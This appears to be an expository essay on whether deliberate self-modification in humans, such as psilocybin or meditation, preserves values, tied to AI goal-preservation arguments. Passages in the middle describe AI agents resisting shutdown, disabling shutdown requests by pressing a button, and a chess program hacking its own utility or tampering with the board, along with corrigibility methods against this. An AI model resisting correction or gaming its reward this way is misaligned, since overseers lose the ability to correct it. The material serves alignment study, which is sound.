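# Whether deliberate changes to one's own mind preserve one's values: the human evidence

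## What it means for values to survive a change of mind

Deliberate self-modification is an action an agent takes to change how its own mind works, whether or not it intends to change its values. People do it through means such as drugs, meditation and therapy. A man who takes psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", to relieve his depression is modifying himself, as is one who takes it hoping to become kinder, and either may find afterwards that he cares about different things. In both cases, the question is whether an agent that deliberately changes how it thinks will still want what it wanted before.

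This matters for AI because a system that can alter its own instructions or training may end up with goals that nobody intended, including the earlier version of the system. Evidence from people cannot settle what such a system would do, but people have long changed their own minds, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Value preservation means that an agent ranks outcomes the same way after a change as before it, apart from differences due to better information. Value drift is a change in an agent's values that the earlier agent did not choose. Someone who goes on a retreat to care less about promotion, and succeeds, has not preserved that value, but he has not drifted either, because he chose the change. Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals against change. Some philosophers expect this tendency in any rational agent, and Gandhi's pill and Parfit's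 Russian nobleman are well-known thought experiments about it. However, an agent can try to protect its goals and fail.

### Values, beliefs, traits and the self

A value is something an agent treats as important across situations and uses to rank its options. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, similarly defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. A terminal value is wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental value is wanted as a means to something else.

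Suppose Anna drives to see her widowed father every Sunday. She values his happiness for its own sake, so it is a terminal value. She also values keeping her old car running, but only because it gets her there; if a train line opened, she could sell the car without regret. Her view that he is lonely on Sundays is a belief. Anna is also punctual and rather short-tempered. These are personality traits, ways she tends to behave whether or not she thinks them worth having. Finally, she has a sense of self, which Kähönen (2023), in *Psychedelic unselfing*, describes as identifying with a body and a personhood, and so perceiving oneself as a distinct and lasting entity.

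Suppose Anna stops visiting her father on Sundays. She may have heard that he has joined a choir that meets that day, in which case her belief about his Sundays has changed but she still values his happiness. Or she may no longer care much about his happiness. A neighbour who sees only the car in the drive cannot tell which of these happened.

Values and traits are easy to confuse because the same word often names both, but many people have a value without the matching trait, or the reverse. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) distinguish valuing kindness, which means finding being kind an important motive, from having the trait, which means generally behaving kindly.

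Psychologists have disagreed about whether the distinction between terminal and instrumental values matters. Milton Rokeach, whose work in the 1970s shaped the field, thought that ends and means function differently, and Schwartz divided his first questionnaire into two lists to match. Schwartz's own research then persuaded him that the distinction "has no substantive importance". Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, nonetheless raise the possibility that deeply ingrained terminal values are more stable. The distinction is hard to do without when asking whether someone's values have been preserved. If a woman cares less about money after a retreat, it matters whether she once wanted money for itself or has merely found that she needs less of it to be safe. The usual questionnaires record her lower rating but don't show which of these is true.

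### Drugs and contemplative practice

Classic psychedelics are drugs that act mainly through the serotonin 2A receptor, a protein on the surface of brain cells. They include LSD, psilocybin, mescaline and DMT, which people often drink in the Amazonian brew ayahuasca. They alter perception, emotion and thought for some hours, and at high doses people can lose the sense of being a separate person. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon* (Evens, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that measured participants before they took the drug and again between one day and one month afterwards. Mood and wellbeing tended to improve. Results for personality, values and attitudes were mixed, and half the studies had 18 participants or fewer.

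Intensive contemplative practice is sustained training of attention, either for many hours a day on retreat or daily over years. A meditator may rest attention on the breath and bring it back each time it wanders, watch thoughts come and go without acting on them, or cultivate goodwill towards other people. Meditators can stop partway through, unlike someone who has taken psilocybin. But many contemplative traditions have moral aims, and teachers often pass on values along with the technique, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the practice or the teaching caused any change in a meditator's values.

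### Schwartz's theory of basic values

To find out whether values changed, researchers need a list of values and a way to score them. Most of the studies of ordinary value change described below use Schwartz's. His theory names ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict because acting on one tends to get in the way of the other.

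Two contrasts sum up the circle. Openness to change (independence and novelty) opposes conservation (order and tradition), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) opposes self-enhancement (power and achievement). Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. People differ widely in which values they put first, but the same values seem to conflict with each other nearly everywhere.

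Changes in values also appear to follow the circle. Across four longitudinal studies, *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) found that when one value gained importance, compatible values gained slightly and conflicting ones lost. This pattern offers a rough check on any claimed transformation. If people rate benevolence higher after a retreat, they should rate power somewhat lower. If all their ratings have gone up, they may only be using the scale more generously.

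Schwartz uses "self-transcendence" to mean concern for others, which a person can have with an ordinary sense of self. Writers on psychedelics also describe "self-transcendent" experiences, in which the boundary of the self seems to loosen or vanish. Kähönen proposes that such experiences shift people towards self-transcendent values. This is a causal hypothesis, and using the same term for the experiences and the values is not evidence for it.

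Schwartz devised two main questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate how important each of 56 or 57 items, such as "equality" or "pleasure", is as a guiding principle, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of what matters to forty different people and rate how similar each person is to them. Most people rate most values as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their scores to get the relative importance of each value.

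### Three kinds of stability

"Her values stayed the same" is a claim about one person. Studies often report results for a group instead, and these can differ greatly from the changes in each person. Suppose ten people rate benevolence from 0 to 10, before and after some event.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4.5 |
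| After, reversed | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| After, all up one | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5.5 |

In the reversed case, the group average is unchanged, although every person has changed and the kindest has traded places with the most callous. A researcher who compared only the averages would report perfect stability. Comparing people's rank order would reveal the change, because it shows whether those who scored high relative to the others still do. The correlation between the old and new orders is 1 if everybody keeps their place, 0 if the old order doesn't help predict the new one, and −1 in this case.

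If everyone's score rises by one point, the average rises, the rank order stays the same, and the correlation between earlier and later scores is exactly 1, even though everyone has changed.

Neither figure shows how one person orders their priorities. Suppose F rated achievement at 6 and benevolence at 5 before the event, and everyone in the group then went up a point on benevolence and down a point on achievement. Everyone keeps the same rank relative to the others on both values, but F now rates benevolence (6) above achievement (5) and may choose differently when a colleague needs help the evening before a deadline. Value preservation is about how an agent ranks outcomes, so the order within a person is the closest of these measures to it. This measure is still incomplete, because two values can keep their order while the gap between them shrinks, and some trade-offs depend on the size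 of that gap.

### Asking before, asking afterwards, and guessing the treatment

A prospective measure asks the same question before and after an event so that the answers can be compared. A retrospective change rating is a person's own estimate, after the event, of how much they have changed. The survey behind *Was retrospective change measurement conducted with Covid-19 containment inconsistent?* used retrospective ratings, asking people whether a given behaviour had decreased, stayed the same or increased since the lockdown began. Such questions are inexpensive to ask, and they are the only option when nobody asked beforehand.

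Retrospective ratings are also poor substitutes for before-and-after assessments. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events* cites research that found only a small relation between the growth people perceived in themselves after an event and the growth that before-and-after assessments showed. A person giving a retrospective rating has to reconstruct their earlier self, probably relying in part on a theory of how people change, which can be wrong. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents put personality traits near the bottom, but panel data on 166,971 people showed traits changing about as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and often more. Because people can overlook real change as well as report change that did not happen,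 a simple correction for exaggeration will not fix retrospective ratings.

Prospective measures also have a weakness, because both answers come from the person being studied. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, notes that people are rarely conscious of how values affect their everyday decisions, which limits what any questionnaire can measure. Ratings by friends and relatives offer one check. Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, found that other people's ratings of someone's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own.

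Drug trials have a further problem, called functional unblinding. A placebo-controlled trial depends on participants not knowing which treatment they received, but they can sometimes work it out from the effects. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* (2026) compared psilocybin with niacin, a vitamin. When asked a year later, 16 of 17 people in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group correctly guessed which they had taken. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which checked whether participants could tell which treatment they had received.

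Knowing which treatment they received could change the values people report even if their actual values stay the same. Someone who has read that psilocybin makes people more loving, and who knows he has had it, may describe himself as more loving. Someone who knows she got the vitamin placebo may be disappointed and rate herself lower, which widens the gap between the groups. *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)*, a scoping review, says that unblinding complicates the results of randomised trials without invalidating them. That seems fair, though unblinding is a bigger concern when the only outcome is how people describe themselves. The problem is worse still for meditation, since people on a three-month retreat always know they are on one.

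### How much values move on their own

Values also shift when nobody intervenes. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. They measured values using items from Rokeach's older survey, which they matched to nine of Schwartz's values. The order of a person's priorities in 2008 correlated with their order in 2020 at 0.61 on average. For a quarter of people the correlation was below 0.47, and a few gave nearly the reverse of their earlier order, which could mean upheaval or careless answering. Priorities were least stable in the youngest generation (0.48) and most stable among baby boomers (0.64).

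The rank-order correlation between people's earlier and later scores, averaged over the nine values, was 0.44 across the twelve years, but it had already fallen to 0.53 after the first year. If that first drop had been real change and had continued at the same pace, almost nothing of the original order would have remained by the twelfth year. Much of the apparent change must therefore be noise or passing moods.

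Other samples give a broadly similar picture, with figures that depend on the questionnaire and the age of the people.

| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch, aged 16 to 84 | 12 years | 0.44 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.55 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 adults, aged 20 to 28 | 4 years, then 4 more | 0.69, then 0.77 |

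The figures in the last row come from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016), which used the Portrait Values Questionnaire. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. It also found preliminary experimental evidence that interventions can change values.

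People's average values change slowly as they age. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) analysed 10,860 people from the same Dutch panel and found that universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), while achievement fell by slightly less. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that self-transcendence rose with age and self-enhancement fell in two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years. Psychedelics and meditation are supposed to shift values in the same direction. Ageing is far too slow to matter in a six-month trial, but over twenty years of meditation the Dutch rate for universalism would add up to 0.4 standard deviations, so long-term meditators need to be compared with other people of the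 same age.

The danger in short studies is that individual scores fluctuate. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite a correlation of 0.75 between two measurements six weeks apart. If scores are equally spread both times, the standard deviation of the change is √(2(1 − r)) times that of the scores, where r is the correlation, which here gives 0.71. About half of all people would then move by nearly half a standard deviation or more in either direction, without taking a drug or going on a retreat. In a group of 18, most of this cancels out, but the average could still shift by a third of a standard deviation by chance. The obvious remedies are a comparison group and more participants.

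Lake and colleagues found that the more important a value is to someone, the more stable it tends to be. For wealth, the correlation over two years was 0.25 at the low end of importance and 0.92 at the high end. Benevolence was an exception, with a correlation for its caring component of about 0.5 at both ends. They point out that earlier interventions aimed at benevolence had succeeded, and suggest that the two findings are connected. If they are right, already caring about benevolence may do little to keep it stable, even though it is the value people most often hope to strengthen in themselves.

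### Three questions for every case

The strength of the evidence for any reported change depends first on what was measured before and after it. Prospective measures with a comparison group are the strongest evidence, and retrospective ratings are much weaker.

One test of whether values have changed is whether conduct changed as well as self-description, since behaviour partly reflects values. Schwartz describes an experiment in which 90 participants divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative split, about twice the rate among everyone else. But the correlation between benevolence and cooperation was only 0.38, so a higher score on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee kinder acts. Conduct alone isn't enough to judge whether values have changed either, as the example of Anna's Sundays shows.

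One test of whether values survived is whether the earlier self would have accepted the result. Evidence on this is scarce. Approval afterwards is weak evidence because people judge the change by the values they now hold, so we would expect them to approve whether their old values survived or were completely replaced. What they said beforehand about their hopes and limits is better evidence, although the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative in a way that leaves the earlier self unable to judge. Many people claim reconnection, a return to values they already held. If this is true, the earlier self should have had little to object to.

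Albert Hofmann, the chemist who first made LSD, recalled a young man who thanked him for it. The man said he had been "100 percent a businessman" with a purely materialistic outlook, and that the drug had given him a feeling for art, literature and philosophy and a deep concern with religious questions. Kähönen takes the story as prima facie evidence that psychedelics sometimes change values radically. The evidence is thin, because nobody had asked the man about art or religion before he took the drug, and the anecdote contains nothing about what he did differently afterwards. His gratitude after the change also doesn't show whether he would have agreed to it beforehand.

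## Gandhi's pill and Parfit's Russian nobleman: protecting present values from later ones

Someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die by violence, and he can see that if he took the pill he would go on to murder. He might be quite content afterwards, but that gives him no reason to take the pill now, because his present concern is for the victims.

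Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, devised this story to explain why a machine that could rewrite its own goals might leave them alone. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* pairs it with a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. If the machine dropped that goal, it would make fewer paperclips, so the change would be a mistake by its present standard. The same reasoning applies to bad goals, so a committed murderer would turn down a pill that made him gentle.

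If the argument holds for people, those who knowingly change their own minds should keep their values or end up with new ones they wanted.

### Omohundro's argument and its premises

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, whatever those goals were. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone acts to counter it.

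In a talk he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why a system pursuing a goal has reason to be careful about modifying itself. A better algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, so it has good reason to change its own software. But a change that subtly alters its goal will last just as long, and could make it act badly, by its present standards, from then on. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to work out exactly what its goals are, so that later versions can keep serving them. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than merely failing to achieve it.

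In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and restricts it to final goals (terminal values). Intelligent agents drop and adopt instrumental goals all the time as they learn more. Anna has reason to protect her concern for her father's happiness, which is a final goal, but not her attachment to her car, which is instrumental.

The argument assumes four things about the agent. The agent must foresee what the change will do, since Gandhi would take the pill if he thought it was aspirin. It must judge the result by its present values rather than by how satisfied it will be afterwards. It must be able to refuse, which Gandhi could not do if someone had dissolved the pill in his tea. And its values must be definite enough to protect, since a man who had never made up his mind about killing would have much less to lose.

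Omohundro uses an argument from economics to defend the last premise for machines. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting its resources and never improving its position by its own standards. Other agents can exploit such inconsistencies, so a system able to inspect itself has reason to remove them. It will end up with something like a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The argument is much less convincing for people, who can't inspect and repair their preferences in this way and can be inconsistent for years without much harm. Bostrom similarly points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a shrewd bookmaker loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs.

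An agent can also meet all four premises and still lose its values by changing itself clumsily. Arbital points out that keeping preferences stable through such changes takes skill as well as the desire to keep them. An agent without that skill can only be very cautious about changing itself or accept the risk of losing its values.

### Three ways to value a future in which one has changed

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it works for only one kind of agent. In their model, at each step t, an agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have next, which can be its current one. It then observes the result. Its history, h, is everything it has done and observed so far, and a utility function, u, gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent's policy,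 π, is its rule for choosing actions, and a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

An action's value is the expected score at this step plus γ times V, the value of everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues compare three versions of this sum. In each, E is the average over the ways the world might respond.

| Agent | Value of an action | Scores the future by | Expects its future choices to follow |
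|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h, π)] | the utility function it will have then | its present policy |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, π)] | its present utility function | its present policy |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, πₜ₊₁)] | its present utility function | the policy it will have after the change |

To see how much these small differences matter, suppose someone offers Anna a pill that will leave her completely satisfied no matter how her father is doing. After taking it, she will stop visiting him, although this Sunday's visit will go ahead either way. She currently scores each week by how happy he is, which is 0.6 when she visits and 0.1 when she doesn't. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 per week. A constant weekly score of s, continued indefinitely, is then worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s.

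If Anna refuses the pill, all three sums come to 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she takes it, the hedonistic sum uses her new scores, which are always 1, and comes to 10. The ignorant sum uses her old scores and the false premise that she will go on visiting, so it stays at 6. The realistic sum uses her old scores and her real future conduct, which gives 0.6 for this week plus 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) for the weeks after it, a total of 1.5.

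| How Anna values her future | Refuse | Take the pill | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | takes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | doesn't mind either way |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently, after which it has no reason to play well. This holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its future conduct. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may ruin itself by accident.

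A realistic agent that starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function will only ever change into versions that also choose the best actions by that function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a possible successor would choose worse, by the original function, in a situation that might arise, then creating it has a lower value than staying the same, so an agent that chooses the best action won't create it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes it compute faster.

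This result is solid, though Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what the agents' calculations measure. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and that its utility depends only on its ordinary actions and what it observes, never on what kind of agent it has become. Both assumptions matter a great deal for people. The second excludes anyone who wants to be a kinder person for its own sake.

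A realistic chess program won't change its goal, but the proof also doesn't rule out that it will tamper with the chessboard software so that it appears to win. Similarly, Anna could go on caring about her father's happiness but arrange never to hear how he is, and a questionnaire would still show her values perfectly preserved.

People probably mix these ways of valuing the future. A man who goes on a retreat because he expects to be happier afterwards may already value his own happiness, and so be reasoning like the realistic agent. Or he may be counting the satisfaction of his later self, whatever that self turns out to want. He would book the same retreat in both cases. But his present values would protect him against a change he would now reject only if he were reasoning in the first way.

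### When the change comes in small steps

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that Gandhi would refuse the murder pill even for $1 million, but is then offered $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. With 99% of his pacifism left, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

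Perhaps Gandhi would decide at the start to take five pills and stop at 95%, the lowest level at which he is sure he would still live by his ideals. But the man who decides about the sixth pill will have only 95% of his original pacifism, and will mind slightly less about losing a little more. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version five points lower, he will go on to 90%, then 85%, and so on. After 100 pills he will have $100 million and no objection to murder, a result that would have horrified him at the start, even though he agreed to every step.

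This doesn't refute the theorem. A realistic agent counts the later pills among the consequences of the first, because its sum includes what its changed successors will really do. It would foresee the whole slide and refuse the first pill, unless it had some way of making itself stop. But the story does show how much foresight the argument requires. Gandhi has to know what this pill will do to him, what he will choose after taking it, and what he will choose after that.

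Alexander points out that refusing the first pill has a cost too, because Gandhi gives up a million dollars to avoid a difference that people might never notice. His solution is for Gandhi to pick a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence. The point may be arbitrary, but it matters because it is the agreed place to stop. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

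Deliberate changes to the mind differ in how closely they resemble this story. A single high dose of psilocybin is more like the original pill, since the person makes one decision and then lives with the effects. Ten years of daily meditation are more like the series, since each sitting is a small choice made by someone whom the earlier sittings may have changed, and a beginner would rarely write down a stopping point. Time alone can have the same effect. Alexander describes sitting down to a computer game fully intending to go to bed at midnight, then deciding at midnight to play for ten more minutes, and deciding the same thing again at ten past.

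### The Russian and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his "later self".

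Years later he does change his mind, and asks her to revoke the document. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit considers two reasons why the wife might think her husband can't. The first is that his judgement has become clouded. If a smoker makes you promise to refuse him cigarettes, you can reasonably ignore his later pleas, because they come from his addiction. But the Russian may be clear-headed in middle age. The second reason is that the man who received her promise no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

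That second reason depends on Parfit's account of personal identity. He holds that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, and that this connection comes in degrees. When it has become weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russia into the Empire and the Soviet Union. Parfit thinks this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible, but he doesn't think it proves her right.

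Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of promises for the sake of argument and shows that it also causes trouble for the young man. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young socialist has no right to sign away land that will belong to a later self. If twenty years have made the husband a new person, they may well have made his wife one too, in which case she never made the promise. And if her first husband has in the relevant sense died, she is his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife. Beck also points out that the husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, traits and projects, so he may have kept some of his right to release her.

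These are good objections to the idea that the young man has moral authority over the older one. They matter less to whether he can get the land to the peasants, because the document will work as long as his wife refuses to revoke it, whether or not he was entitled to sign it.

Each of these precommitments relies on someone's values staying stable. Gandhi's oath works only if he still cares about keeping oaths later. Leaving his valuables with a friend works only while he wants them back, so a practice that made him indifferent to possessions would defeat it. The Russian's document doesn't depend on his own later wishes, but it does depend on his wife's.

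These devices preserve a person's values only by stopping him from taking the next pill. Otherwise they secure, at most, one result he used to want, and his values still drift. The Russian nobleman's peasants may get their land even if he has come to despise them.

The nobleman may also have secured the wrong result. Suppose he gives up his plan because he has learned that the peasants on a neighbouring estate lost their land to moneylenders within a year, and he now wants to help them some other way. His terminal value, the peasants' welfare, has survived, and only his beliefs about how to serve it have changed. The document would still give the land away. His wife could tell whether he had learned something or stopped caring, but he made her promise not to use her judgement. A better promise might have been to refuse him unless he could give reasons that his younger self would have accepted.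 That would be harder to enforce, and if he wanted to keep the estate, he would have years to come up with such reasons.

### Agents that want correction

Omohundro himself allowed for agents that would choose to change their goals. One has a goal about its own goals, such as wanting its stored utility function to have the value zero. Another needs a lot of resources to store its full utility function, so it deletes a part that it never expects to use. A third gives itself a real desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm it, and lets an enemy see that desire to deter them. He thought the first two were unlikely to matter much. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that criminal systems may accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment.

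Bostrom's exceptions are closer to ordinary human life. People may change their goals so that others can trust them, or because others care what their goals are. They may also have a terminal value about their own values, such as wanting to be moved by compassion. His example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. This person foresees the change in their values and goes ahead anyway, perhaps because they already want to be someone who loves another person in that way, or because they want the life of a parent and accept the new love as part of it.

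Someone like this can meet all of Omohundro's premises and still welcome the change. A novice who enters a monastery to lose her ambition has judged the change by her present values and approved of it. The argument for goal preservation therefore implies only that people will avoid changes they disapprove of. Their values may still change, because some people disapprove of their own current desires.

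People may also accept correction because they aren't sure what they value, or because they think someone else can see their mistakes better than they can. AI designers have tried to build a similar willingness, called corrigibility, into their systems. A corrigible system has no incentive to avoid changes to its goals that come through an approved channel. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an earlier approach in which an AI agent tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. A request to shut down is then evidence that the person wants it to shut down, so the agent has a reason to comply. This works only if the agent is already trying to do what the person wants, which is hard to arrange.

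Hudson's own method can start from almost any goal. In one example, a software agent moves across a grid to reach a target. It must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Left alone, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid it to refuse, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes out of its way to trigger the requests.

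Hudson first gives the agent a free way to refuse any update, so it has no reason to spend effort on detours. The agent then receives a new goal, which rewards each action as soon as the agent chooses it. Whether or not the agent actually refuses updates, the reward includes the value the action would have under the old goal if it refused them all. Accepting updates adds a small bonus. The reward is therefore Q(action, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(action, refuse) if it doesn't, where Q is the value under the old goal and δ is the bonus. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the agent's options look like this.

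| Option | Value under the old goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 8 | 8.1 |

Going straight to the target and accepting updates was the worst option under the old goal and is now the best. Hudson proves that this method works for any goal that does not include its own preservation, and that under certain conditions it does not reduce performance. He supports the proof with experiments on simple grid worlds and language models. A weakness is that the method does not strictly discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so leaves it no worse off, so designers have to make sure that every way of blocking them leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

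This is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because Hudson's agent doesn't value its future in any of their three ways. It cares only about the reward for its present choice, which later changes to its goals don't affect. Goal preservation therefore follows from caring about the future in a particular way, and an agent built differently need not have it. People do care about their futures, so this agent isn't a model of them, and the uncertain agent is a closer match.

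### What the argument predicts for people

Most people who can see that a drug or practice would destroy something they care about will probably avoid it. Someone who dreads becoming less ambitious, or losing her faith, is unlikely to volunteer for a psilocybin trial or a three-month retreat. Researchers will therefore mainly study people who were willing to change, and it would not be surprising if few of them regretted changing.

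The argument predicts that people who do go ahead will change in their beliefs, moods and instrumental values, but that their terminal values will change only in ways they already hoped for. If many of them lose a terminal value they had wanted to keep, at least one of the premises doesn't hold for them. To test this, someone has to ask them beforehand which values they want to keep. Afterwards, it is too easy to explain any change as something the person had wanted all along, just as one can always credit a new parent with an earlier wish to love a child, and then no result could count against the argument.

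The premise most obviously in doubt is that people can foresee how a change will affect them. Someone who has never taken a psychedelic may not be able to imagine what it will do to them, and L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences nobody can. People may also fail to judge the future by their present values. A severely depressed man who wants only to stop suffering might reasonably accept the pill that Anna refused. Refusing may also be difficult once the change has begun. A person who has swallowed psilocybin can't back out an hour later, and a meditator can stop at any time but may no longer want to.

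The premise that people have definite values to protect may be the weakest of the four. In the twelve-year Dutch study, adults reordered their priorities considerably, though some of the apparent change was noise. Bostrom suspects that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If he is right, a man who comes home from a retreat caring less about promotion may not know whether he has changed his values or only found out what they were.

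## Psilocybin trials and surveys that measured values and personality

### The Johns Hopkins trials

Much of the modern evidence on psilocybin and values comes from Johns Hopkins University. In a trial published in 2006, researchers there recruited 36 healthy adults who had never taken a hallucinogen and who regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities. Over two or three sessions, the volunteers took a high dose of psilocybin (30 mg per 70 kg of body weight) and, for comparison, methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. About two-thirds ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. The researchers concluded that volunteers saw the experiences as having "substantial and sustained personal meaning and spiritual significance" (quoted in *Chaplains in Psychedelic Assisted Therapy*).

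According to a review, *Depression, Mindfulness, and Psilocybin*, volunteers reported better attitudes and behaviour two months after taking psilocybin, and people who knew them agreed. The volunteers still reported such changes at 14 months. In both cases, they were looking back and crediting the changes to psilocybin when researchers asked. But their scores on questionnaires about personality, quality of life, religious faith and spiritual wellbeing did not change significantly between the start of the trial and 14 months.

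A later analysis did find a change on a before-and-after measure. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin*, combined the 2006 volunteers with 18 more from a second Johns Hopkins trial. They examined five broad personality traits: neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, which covers imagination, curiosity and interest in art. Openness rose significantly after a high dose. It was still higher more than a year later among people who had a mystical experience during the session, meaning a sense of unity and sacredness outside ordinary time and space.

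This finding attracted attention because personality is mostly stable after age 30. However, the researchers devised the analysis after the trials were over, and nobody can randomly assign people to have a mystical experience, so those who have one may already differ from those who don't. Openness is also a trait, not a value, so someone could become more imaginative and fonder of music without changing their mind about what matters most.

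In 2018 the Johns Hopkins group published a trial that combined psilocybin with spiritual practice. The researchers advertised for people interested in developing their spiritual lives, and 75 completed the study. They taught all the participants to meditate, do brief awareness exercises during the day, and keep a journal. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of 25, which differed in psilocybin dose and in the amount of support for the practices. Everyone had two psilocybin sessions about a month apart, and the final assessment came four months after the second.

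| | Low dose, standard support | High dose, standard support | High dose, high support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin per 70 kg, first and second session | 1 mg, 1 mg | 20 mg, 30 mg | 20 mg, 30 mg |
| Hours with guides | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| Minutes of meditation a day | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Altruistic effects they credited to the sessions (% of maximum) | 21 | 53 | 67 |
| Improvement according to people who knew them (points) | 3.2 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

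To conceal the dose, the researchers told everyone that doses could range from very low to high and that each participant would have at least one fairly high dose. The low-dose group received theirs in a third session after the final assessment. When the trial ended, none of the five main guides had worked out the design. This is a better control than an inert pill, but participants who took 30 mg and felt outside time and space probably didn't think they had taken 1 mg.

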